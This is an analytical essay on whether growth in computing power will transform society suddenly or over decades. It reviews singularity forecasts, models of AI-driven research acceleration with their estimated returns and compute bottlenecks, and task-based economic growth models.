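# Will Growing Computing Power Transform Society Suddenly or Slowly?

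## What a sharp transition would be, and what a slow one would be

Computing power, or compute, is the number of calculations that the available computer chips can perform. It has grown exponentially for decades, doubling at fairly regular intervals. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) need compute to train their systems and to run them for users, and more compute has generally brought more capable AI. Some people expect this growth to end in a singularity, a hypothetical point at which technological progress becomes so fast that society changes beyond prediction. Others expect AI to spread the way electricity and computers did, over decades, because firms and public institutions are slow to absorb new technology.

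Many people on both sides think AI could change society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and they disagree largely about how long that would take. A sharp transition is a change of that size that is mostly over within a few years, while a slow one takes several decades.

### From chips to a changed society

Several things have to happen before a new data centre changes how people live. More computing power has to produce more capable AI. Companies have to turn that AI into useful products. Firms and individuals have to adopt them, and then use them for enough of what they do to change the economy and society.

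Researchers call these steps invention, innovation and diffusion. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) use "invention" for the development of new AI methods, such as the large language models behind chatbots, and "innovation" for the development of products that consumers and businesses can use. The economist Bronwyn Hall (2004), in *Innovation and Diffusion*, describes diffusion as the process by which individuals and firms adopt a new technology or replace an older one with it. Diffusion should also include how heavily each of them uses the technology, since an accountant who consults a chatbot once a month and one who works with it all day both count as adopters. A review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent work, gives an example from the law. A new language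 model is an invention, a better legal research tool that runs on it is an innovation, and getting law firms to adopt the tool widely is diffusion.

In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan splits diffusion into early adoption and later adaptation, and gives an example of each stage and a way to measure it. Computing power comes before all of these stages.

| Link in the chain | Stage | Example | Measure |
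|---|---|---|---|
| More computing power | Input to invention | A new data centre | Calculations per second |
| More capable AI | Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks (standard tests) |
| Useful products | Innovation | An AI code editor | Uplift studies, which compare people's work with and without the product |
| Adoption by firms and people | Diffusion: early adoption | Individuals who make simple apps with AI | Surveys |
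| A changed economy and society | Diffusion: adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators |

Any of these links can be fast while the next one is slow. AI can pass the bar exam but, as Narayanan notes, lawyers do not answer bar exam questions all day, so a jump in exam scores may not produce a tool that a law firm would pay for. Air traffic control is an example from the far end of the chain. According to Narayanan and Kapoor's follow-up essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, it still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the harm from failing to modernise has become obvious.

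Even plainly better ideas take time to spread. Hall begins with a macaque in southern Japan that started washing its sweet potatoes in 1953. Within ten years this was normal in the monkey's immediate group, and by 1983 the habit had spread completely. For human inventions, Hall cites the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg, who noted in 1976 that diffusion is slow overall and that its pace varies widely from one invention to another. The variation matters as much as the slowness, because an average over past inventions does not show how fast AI will spread.

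Much of the disagreement about AI comes from people thinking about different links in the chain. A researcher who points to benchmark scores and an economist who points to flat productivity statistics can both be right. Later links can also affect earlier ones. If AI becomes good at AI research, only the AI laboratories need to adopt it for that purpose, and progress inside them could run far ahead of adoption in the rest of the economy.

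### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

Forecasts of runaway progress are older than computers. The historian Henry Adams extended the doubling pattern of coal extraction to human thought and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest (Fisher and Severini, 2025, *Making AI Inevitable*). The word "singularity" entered the discussion in the 1950s, when the mathematician John von Neumann remarked to his colleague Stanislaw Ulam that accelerating technology seemed to be approaching a singularity, beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue.

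The statistician I. J. Good described how a sharp transition could happen. Good (1962) imagined a machine about as intelligent as a small lizard. A machine to match a human baby would cost many times more, but one to match the baby Newton would then cost only a little extra. People could educate this last machine, teach it how it worked and ask it to design a larger and more economical one, which would lead to "explosive development in science". In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines. His argument requires only one machine that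 is good enough at designing machines, not a steady trend in chips. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but no one did.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) argued that creating any intelligence greater than human would bring about the singularity. He listed four ways this could happen: superhuman computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human brain. The first three depended largely on better hardware, whose progress had followed a remarkably steady curve. Largely because of that trend, Vinge expected the means to create superhuman intelligence to exist within thirty years, by 2023. He also said he would be surprised if the event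 came before 2005 or after 2030, and four years of that window remain.

Vinge, who did most to establish the idea of a sudden transition, thought the change would be quicker than any earlier technical revolution, and wondered what the world would look like "a month or two (or a day or two)" afterwards. He reasoned that animals adapt little faster than natural selection lets them, while humans solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying out possibilities in their heads. Minds that ran such trials faster still would leave humans behind in the same way. He also thought competition would keep development going, since a government that banned an advance would only ensure that someone else got it first. But he expected this rapid change only if superhuman intelligence was possible. Otherwise he expected "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed", which is close to what believers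 in a prolonged transition expect.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil attributes a sharp transition to the acceleration of technology as a whole, which he calls the law of accelerating returns in *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*. Progress in a single technology speeds up and then levels off in an S-shaped curve, but another technology takes over, and Kurzweil holds that the succession as a whole keeps accelerating. He estimates that the rate of progress doubles every ten years, which would multiply it about a thousandfold over a century. He expects growth to look "essentially vertical" before the middle of this century, and people to be merging with their machines by then.

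Kurzweil's date for the singularity is 2045. AI Impacts, in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, reconstructed the arithmetic behind it:

- All living human brains together perform about 10²⁶ calculations per second.
- In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second. If the world spends $1 trillion a year on computing, it will add capacity equal to all those brains every year.
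- In the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, and the same spending will add a billion times the capacity of all those brains every year.

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, found it unclear why the singularity would come only at the factor of a billion, since adding the equivalent of all human brains each year would already seem disruptive. The calculation also covers only hardware. Kurzweil agreed that software was even more critical and argued that brain research was advancing exponentially, but he never showed that the research would be finished in time.

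The three accounts use "singularity" in different senses, and the mathematical sense is stricter than any of them. The function y = 1/x has a singularity at zero because y grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero. Exponential growth has a fixed doubling time and stays finite at every date, and Kurzweil concedes that his curve also stays finite. To reach infinity at a definite date, growth has to keep speeding up. If output doubles in ten years, then in five, then in two and a half, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit within twenty years. This is a singularity in a growth model. No real economy can produce an infinite amount, so the result means that growth accelerates until something outside the model stops it.

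In everyday use, the word "singularity" has become looser. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity", and also that the curve had no single decisive tipping point. Vinge would hardly have called that a singularity. A sharp transition requires only a very large change in a few years, not infinite output or an unpredictable future.

### Three meanings of "fast"

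"Fast" can describe progress in AI, growth in the economy or change in society, and these need not go together.

A report published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, measures the speed of AI progress as the time between two levels of ability. At the lower level, AI could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020. At the higher level, it could automate all of them. Because the measure depends only on what AI could do, progress could count as very fast even if no one had yet automated anything.

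In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano defined a "slow takeoff" as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Most people would still consider this a sharp transition, because doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, while an economy growing by 3 percent a year takes about 23 years to double. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "slow takeoff" for a process that lasts decades or centuries, and "fast takeoff" for one that lasts minutes to days.

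In *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling*, AI Impacts applied a general form of the test to estimates of past world output. It looked for cases in which output doubled in some number of years before it had ever doubled in four times that number. It found two, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and a less certain one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginnings of agriculture. The Industrial Revolution does not qualify, because growth had been picking up before it. A one-year doubling with no four-year doubling before it would therefore be the first such case in several thousand years, although the oldest figures are very rough.

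*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes a weakness in the test. While the part of the economy that AI drives is small, it can improve steadily for years and barely move the total. By the time it is large enough to show up in world output, it may be growing so quickly that the four-year doubling does not come first. Gradual technical progress would then look like a sudden jump. The test also does little to separate a sharp transition from a prolonged one. Somebody who expects AI to spread like electricity expects neither doubling, so it is more useful to watch for whether output ever doubles in four years.

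There is no agreed measure of social change. World output could miss some of it, since AI companions, for example, could affect a great many people while barely changing output. Social change is also harder to predict than the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 description of what AI would look like by 2026. They judge his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" and those about its social effects mostly wrong in direction, which Kokotajlo conceded in a conversation with one of them. One forecaster is thin evidence, but there are other examples. Most observers did not foresee the rise of AI companions, and many predicted AI manipulation of elections that had not happened when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote.

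### The two positions

People who expect a sharp transition think AI will do more and more of the work of improving AI, so that years of progress take months or less. This is the modern form of Good's intelligence explosion. They also expect the resulting systems to be so capable, and going without them such a disadvantage, that people will overcome the usual obstacles to adopting them. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and several others, is the best-known recent version of this view.

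People who expect a prolonged transition think that most of the obstacles lie in habits, organisations and laws, and that better AI does not remove them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic and social effects to take decades, even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly. They still think AI is important, and compare it to electricity. Fisher and Severini argue that such disputes depend more on beliefs about how technology has changed societies in the past than on technical facts about AI. That fairly describes much of the debate, though several of these beliefs can be tested against evidence.

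The slow view has two premises, which can be tested separately. The first is that large firms will deploy AI step by step, as they did earlier technologies. The second is that human-level AI, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as human workers, is still a long research effort away. If firms move quickly, AI well short of human level could transform the economy within years. If human-level AI arrives soon, the caution of existing firms may matter less, because new firms could use AI in every job from the start and compete with them. Narayanan and Kapoor base their case mainly on deployment. They think AI researchers are nowhere close to a system that can keep improving itself, but they say their conclusion does not depend on that belief.

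## Whether more computing power makes AI improve itself ever faster

Human-level AI could arrive soon if AI takes over the research, even if human researchers would need a long time to develop it themselves. Each improvement would then increase the capacity to make the next one. More computing power would also help, because AI companies could run more AI researchers or run them faster. Whether this would lead to an intelligence explosion depends on how quickly the research gets harder and how much of it requires something other than thinking.

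### The speed-doubling argument

The simplest argument is only about the speed of computers. Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years, and that AIs as capable as human researchers take over the work of making computers faster. Their first doubling takes two years. They then run on computers twice as fast, so they get through the next two years of work in one year, and the two years after that in six months. The doublings take

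2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years,

and infinitely many of them fit into that time, which makes this a singularity in the mathematical sense. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, calls it the most compelling argument for a singularity. He credits it to a 1985 paper by Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, and quotes a version that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. If the argument is valid, Hutter notes, then Moore's law (the regular doubling of computing power) in a sense predicts its own breakdown, through an enormous acceleration instead of the slowdown that people usually expect.

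The sum comes to four years only if every doubling requires the same two years of work. If each doubling requires 1.5 times as much work as the one before, each takes three-quarters as long, and the total rises to eight years. If each requires twice as much, the extra work cancels out the extra speed, and computers keep doubling in speed every two years. If each requires more than twice as much, the doublings get slower.

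The argument also requires AIs to do all of the work, since any part that people keep would still run at human speed. And the work must consist of thinking. Hutter imagines robots in factories building the new computers at an ever faster pace, but today a new generation of chips can require new factories, which take years to build. Finally, there must be room for improvement. Hutter expects the laws of physics to rule out an infinite result. He adds that today's computers are so far from the physical limits that the process could transform the world long before it reached them, though engineering problems might stop it much earlier.

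Faster thinking is not necessarily better. Hutter distinguishes a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion, and points out that if everything in a simulated society sped up by the same factor, its members would notice nothing. A mediocre researcher running a thousand times faster would still produce mediocre work, but the speed alone could be a very large change for people outside the computer.

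### Naam, Hertling and Thorstad

In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the science-fiction writer Ramez Naam objects that the difficulty of most interesting problems grows much faster than their size. Chemists have been simulating molecules since the 1950s, and the simulations are still hard even though a dollar now buys trillions of times more computing power than it did then. Even the fastest approximate methods need four times the computation for a system twice the size.

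Naam applies the same rule to the design of minds. If difficulty grows with the square of intelligence, a machine twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it can design a successor √2 times as intelligent as itself, a gain of 41 percent. The successor is a better designer by a factor of only √2, so its own gain is the square root of that, or 19 percent. The next gain is 9 percent. Multiplied together, all the later gains come to

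2^(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 2,

so the machine's descendants never get past twice its intelligence.

Naam's arithmetic is right, but it rests on the odd assumption that a designer can improve on itself only to the extent that it improved on its own designers. This implies that a team that stayed equally intelligent would make no progress, but real teams make progress for decades because they build on what they have already found.

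Naam's other example is Intel, which uses tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, which then run the software for designing the next ones. Naam argues that this loop helped to sustain Moore's law without speeding it up, since the time per doubling stayed roughly constant. Intel's engineers did not have to become twice as clever for each doubling. This is good evidence that a feedback loop does not have to make doublings come ever faster. In Solomonoff's argument, however, faster processors also provide more engineers, which they did not do for Intel.

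William Hertling, a fellow science-fiction writer, agreed with Naam that no AI would redesign itself within days. He imagined one that ran on 10,000 computers and had 1,000 ideas to test. At twelve hours per idea, one round of improvements would take 1.4 years. But he thought Naam had left out computing power. If Moore's law continued, the same AI would need only 100 computers ten years later, and one computer ten years after that. People could then run an enormous number of copies, or run it 10,000 times faster, even if nobody had made it more intelligent.

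David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) makes the most thorough philosophical case against an intelligence explosion. He grants that AI may approach human intelligence, but rejects the claim that it would then improve at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs strong evidence, because fast growth often levels off. For example, a well-known 1960 model predicted that the world's population would reach infinity by 2026, but the United Nations now expects it to level off at around 11 billion.

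Thorstad gives other reasons the growth might slow. Good ideas become harder to find. In the United States, a billion dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. He argues that this difficulty comes from the problems themselves, so AI researchers would face it too. A single bottleneck can also limit overall progress. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time is eliminated and the rest is unchanged, the algorithm runs only ten times faster. Chips are running into physical limits, with transistors about ten times the width of an atom. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in performance.

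The last of these reasons is weaker than it looks. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that chess ratings are logarithmic. If a program gains the same number of rating points every year, its odds of beating a fixed opponent are multiplied by the same factor each year. Its progress is linear in rating points but exponential in odds, and it is unclear which scale tells us more about intelligence.

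Thorstad is more convincing when he responds to other philosophers' arguments for an explosion. David Chalmers argued that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was that Alan Turing could design a computer and an average person could design nothing important, though the difference in intelligence between them was fairly small. As Thorstad replies, this is one observation from the very beginning of the field, when easy discoveries remained. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. Nick Bostrom gave more detailed reasons, for example that a computer emulation of a human brain would allow a series of quick improvements once it existed. Thorstad finds some of these scenarios plausible but sees no reason to think the improvements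 would continue long enough to produce an explosion.

A sharp transition, however, requires much less progress than the scenario Thorstad argues against. A burst of progress that ended well short of godlike machines could still transform an economy, and he concedes that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. The effect of diminishing returns also depends on whether ideas get harder to find faster than the research workforce grows, which economists have tried to measure.

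### Returns to research effort

Chan, Winter and colleagues present the modern version of the argument in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). The authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic. They focus on software and hold the stock of chips fixed, because a company can use an improved AI system for research almost immediately, while better hardware takes years to arrive.

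Hertling expected it to take twenty years after the first human-level AI before there was enough computing power to run vast numbers of copies. Much of that computing power already exists. According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day, and AI systems use about 500,000 tokens on a research task of up to one working day. That gives a workforce of 20 million, which they say could be off by a factor of ten either way, compared with the thousands of researchers the leading companies now employ. The estimate applies only once AI can do expert-level research, and only if such AI costs about as much to run as today's systems.

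To see whether such a workforce would speed itself up, let A be the quality of AI software and E the effective amount of research labour. Chan and colleagues use an equation that is common in the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here β says how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves, and λ says how much extra researchers add to the pace. If λ is 0.5, for example, it takes four times as many researchers to double the pace. Once AI does all of the research, software that is twice as good supplies twice as much research labour on the same chips, so E grows in proportion to A. Leaving out a constant, the growth rate of software is then

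(1/A) · dA/dt = A^(λ−β).

The growth rate of software rises as software improves if λ is larger than β, that is, if r = λ/β is above 1. The ratio r, which economists call the returns to research effort, is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. At r = 1, the growing workforce exactly offsets the growing difficulty, and software keeps doubling at fixed intervals.

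Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the previous one. The table shows the result in months for three values of r, with β set to 1. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the recent pace of software progress that Chan and colleagues use.

| Doubling of software quality | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Second | 5.5 | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| Third | 6.8 | 4.5 | 2.3 |
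| Fourth | 8.4 | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| Fifth | 10.3 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| All five, roughly | 36 | 23 | 13 |

Five doublings make the software 32 times as good. At r = 1.5, an infinite series of doublings would take about 15 months in total. At r = 0.7, progress keeps slowing but never reaches a ceiling like the one in Naam's calculation.

Chan and colleagues use estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who drew on historical data from three subfields of AI research and found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaged over the three, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the last. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as now, and what takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks. This assumes that AI has fully automated the research, that r stays constant and that nothing else slows progress.

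The estimates of r are uncertain. Their 90 percent intervals run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21, so only one of the three excludes a slowdown. A separate estimate for computer chess has a central value of 0.83. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting people who had published papers, which could bias the result in either direction. Computing power also grew very quickly in the years their data cover, so some of the gains they attribute to research may have come from bigger computers. If so, r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips. But most estimates leave out improvements developers make after a model's initial training, and including these would raise r.

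The figure of 17 months depends on λ as well as r. The average λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. Most models of this kind cap λ at 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. With the same r but a λ of 1, the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months, and with a λ of 0.5 it takes about 44. Whether progress accelerates depends on r alone, but λ greatly affects how long governments and firms have to react.

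Thorstad's main example of diminishing returns is a finding that research productivity in semiconductors fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014. Keeping up Moore's law therefore took about 18 times the research effort, or a little over four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. That is roughly five doublings of output for each doubling of input, so r was still far above 1 even though returns diminished severely. But much of that input was money for equipment, which a larger workforce of AI researchers would not supply.

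### Computing power for experiments

AI systems that do research need computing power both to run and to test their ideas. If testing can't keep up, adding more of these systems will mostly add to the backlog of untested ideas. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how serious this problem is by estimating the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power, which is how easily more of one makes up for less of the other.

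If the elasticity is above 1, extra thinking can replace experiments, for instance by helping researchers choose them more carefully or run smaller ones. An r above 1 is then enough for an explosion. If the elasticity is below 1, a fixed amount of computing power caps research effort, however many AI researchers there are. Progress could then accelerate only if ideas became easier to find as the field advanced. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI.

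The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations, each of one company in one year. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. If companies responded by using much more of it per employee, that suggests computing power and employees are good substitutes. On this reading of the data, the elasticity of substitution is 2.58.

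The second reading accounts for the growth of AI models. Testing whether an idea works in the largest models may require an experiment of nearly that size, and such experiments became more expensive even as each calculation became cheaper. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the analysis with the number of near-frontier experiments in place of raw computing power, and estimated an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that additional researchers contribute nothing without additional experiments. More efficient algorithms would not help, because they reduce the cost of experiments and the size of the computations those experiments have to imitate by the same proportion.

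The same 27 observations support opposite conclusions, depending on whether researchers can learn enough about large models from small experiments. Some methods that work in small models fail in large ones. But researchers already extrapolate successfully from very small models, and AI researchers might find better ways to do so.

The data are also poor. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they relied on a news report about OpenAI in 2024 and assumed that every company in every year used one-third as much computing for research as for training. In the second analysis, this means assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite a later estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much research and development computing for experiments as for final training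 runs in 2024. The two figures may define research differently, and using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did. The best test would be for a company to give its research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an easier test, which is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

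Computing power might also limit progress because some algorithms are much better than their predecessors only on large computers. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithms for initial training have improved by a factor of 2.5 a year at the largest scale but only 1.5 at small scale. In the extreme case, a better algorithm has no benefit until somebody builds a computer large enough to exploit it, and AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would soon run out of useful discoveries. The speed of progress would then depend on how fast the chip supply grew, even after AI had taken over the research.

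### Tasks that resist automation

The 17-month calculation starts from the moment AI does all of the research. Karthik Tadepalli (2026) drops this assumption in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. In his model, AI can do some research tasks and people have to do the rest. Extra work on one task only partly makes up for a lack of work on another.

AI then has to become both more efficient, so that the same chips do more work on tasks AI can already do, and more capable, so that fewer tasks are left for people. If only efficiency improves, the human tasks eventually hold back everything else. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of AI labour has to cover more and more tasks. Tadepalli calculates a return for each, similar to r, and an explosion requires both to be above 1. Research doesn't have to become fully automatic, as long as the part that people do shrinks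 fast enough.

Tadepalli uses time horizons to estimate how fast the work left to humans shrinks. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it succeeds at half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. On a set of software and research tasks from the evaluation organisation METR, the horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes a little under half of this growth to better software. He then looks at how long METR's tasks take people and concludes that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work still left to humans.

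This gives a return of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. The capability figure depends heavily on how well one task can substitute for another, but even with no substitution, Tadepalli's other central values would give about 1.35. The efficiency figure is only just above the threshold of 1. When he varied all the inputs over their plausible ranges, both returns exceeded 1 in 49 percent of the simulations. He warns against reading the 49 percent as a probability, since he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence. His model also leaves out the computing power that experiments and training need.

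Efficiency progress accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than all the other inputs combined. Explosions occurred in none of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth. Published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, and AI companies could probably narrow that range considerably using their own records.

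I would not put as much weight on the reassuring figure for capability.

Tadepalli measures the difficulty of a task by its length, but research can be difficult in other ways. For example, deciding which idea deserves a year's supply of computing power differs from fixing a bug in more than length. Chan and colleagues say nobody has good data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would hold back progress.

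If AI is much better at some parts of the work than at others, progress may come in spurts. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a system that needs two processes, where the total computing power used is the sum of what each one uses. If each uses half, and AI researchers cut one to almost nothing while the other stays the same, the whole system becomes about twice as efficient. Further gains then have to wait until AI gets better at improving the other process.

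### The length of a training run

Training a leading model can take three months or more, and an improvement that only takes effect in the next model has to wait for that training to finish. Ord calls the time each trip around the feedback loop takes the generation time. He proves that a singularity is possible only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite time. Solomonoff's series meets this condition because each step takes half as long as the last. Steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on also shrink towards zero, but too slowly, because their sum grows without limit. If the generation time has a minimum above zero, there can be no singularity, however much AI improves with each step.

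Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely. Some loops can take only seconds, such as rewriting the software around a model, but he expects their gains to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. He finds it plausible that progress would speed up while automation shortened the loop, then grow exponentially at a steady but much faster rate, and finally level off.

This rules out infinite improvement, which hardly anyone expected, but a sharp transition is still quite possible. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, every doubling from the third onwards takes less than three months. Seventeen months would allow only five or six consecutive three-month training runs. For software to improve 512-fold in that time (nine doublings), each generation would have to be about three times as efficient as the one before. At today's pace, efficiency rises about 1.6-fold in three months. Threefold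 gains would be hard to achieve, but a fixed training time does not make them impossible. Developers can also keep improving a model after its initial training, or use more efficient methods to train the next one sooner. Chan and colleagues do not know how much either would help.

### From faster research to more capable AI

AI already does a growing share of the work inside AI companies, so the feedback loop exists. Cunningham and colleagues asked whether it is strong enough to keep accelerating progress without more computing power or human staff. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimate that the loop sustains itself if a one-point rise in the index makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive.

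To find the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. At the start of this period, it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. By spring 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that it made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated their gains, but they also think the benefit per point is rising, so the average probably understates the current figure.

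The threshold depends on r, which they set to 1. If r were 1.4, close to the average Chan and colleagues use, the threshold would fall to 11 percent. At 1.9, the highest of the central estimates, it would be 8 percent, and the loop would already be sustaining itself. The data are too rough to show whether AI research is now above or below the threshold.

Even a self-sustaining loop might improve only some abilities. The loop depends on AI being good at AI research, and AI could become superb at research, mathematics and programming without getting much better at running a hospital. Programs and proofs are easy to check, so an AI can make many attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. Chan and colleagues note that in fields such as biology, feedback from the real world is slower, noisier or more expensive.

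Tom Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, goes further, arguing that automating AI research would not quickly produce AI that is superhuman at everything. In his view, AI gets good at what it can practise. Programming is unusual because the written record of the work is the work itself, and the internet is full of it. Most jobs leave only descriptions and advice. Reed writes that "There is no Github for closing a Series B", meaning that no public archive shows each step founders take to raise money from investors. He argues that simulations would not fill the gap, because much of the missing information, such as what customers will want, does not exist until somebody tries to sell them something. AI systems doing research while confined to a data centre would keep improving their test scores but have no way of knowing whether they were getting better at the real task.

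People learn unfamiliar jobs in months from very little data, and automated researchers might discover how to build AI that can do the same. Reed doubts that these researchers could recognise the best learning method without a varied set of real problems to test it on. That is a good reason to expect a delay, but companies that sell AI to many kinds of customers already encounter such problems, and an AI that learned quickly might not need much time in each new job. If Reed is right, firms that are slow to deploy AI would also slow its progress at the work those firms do.

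## Growth models in which the slowest tasks set the pace

Even if AI speeds up its own research, economic growth will depend on how much the tasks still left to people hold back everything else. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) calls a necessary task a weak link if it limits total output however well people or machines do the other tasks. One of his examples is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings had become brittle in the cold. Another is radiology. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. There are more radiologists today, and they earn more, because they do much besides reading scans.

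Weak links explain Baumol's cost disease, named after the economist William Baumol. A haircut takes about as long as it did a century ago, while a factory worker makes far more goods in an hour. Barbers' pay still has to keep up with factory pay, or barbers would take factory jobs instead, so haircuts become more expensive relative to goods and take up a larger share of spending. As this happens across many services, the economy's growth rate falls towards that of its slowest parts.

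Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, applied this idea to AI, treating it as the latest stage of more than 200 years of automation. In their model, bottlenecks can keep growth modest for as long as people do some of the work, but growth can explode if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas. The model leaves open how long it would take to automate the last human tasks, which Jones and Tonetti (2026) tried to estimate from American data in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*

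### The task model

In Jones and Tonetti's model, the economy produces output Y by completing many tasks. If Yᵢ is the amount of task i that people or machines complete, then, leaving out constants,

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.3. Any value below 1 makes every task necessary. With two tasks and σ = 0.5, the equation becomes Y = 1/(1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂). If workers complete 2 units of each task, output is 1. If a machine then completes infinitely many units of the first task, output rises only to 2.

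Within a single task, people and machines are perfect substitutes, and firms use whichever is cheaper. A firm gains nothing at first from switching to a machine, because it switches when the two cost the same. It benefits later because machines improve faster than people at the same task. Jones and Tonetti estimate that in American private business since 1950, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people and have taken over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

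These gains account for most of the growth in total factor productivity, the growth in output that more labour and capital do not explain. It averaged 1.2 percent a year from 1950 to 2023. Jones and Tonetti calculate that at least 87 percent of this growth would have been lost if machines had improved just as fast but had never taken over any task that people still did in 1950.

### The value of doing some tasks infinitely well

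Suppose that AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that now earn a share s of GDP. In a competitive economy, a group of tasks earns the same share of GDP as it contributes to the sum in the equation. Because the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, infinite output turns that group's contribution into zero, which leaves 1 − s of the original sum. If nothing else changes,

(new output / old output)^((σ−1)/σ) = 1 − s,

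and therefore

new output / old output = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

Jones and Tonetti apply this to software, which is about 2 percent of American GDP, and to cognitive labour, meaning anything a remote worker could do with a computer. Labour earns about two-thirds of GDP, and they assume half of that share goes to cognitive work. The table shows how much GDP would rise.

| Tasks done infinitely well | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
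|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of GDP | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| Cognitive labour, one-third of GDP | 19% | 50% | 238% |

(The formula gives the 19 percent shown in the table, though Jones and Tonetti print 18.) With σ = 0.3, an unlimited supply of perfect office workers would add about as much to GDP as nine years of growth at 2 percent. But the result is very sensitive to σ. As σ approaches 1, no task is essential any longer and the gain becomes infinite.

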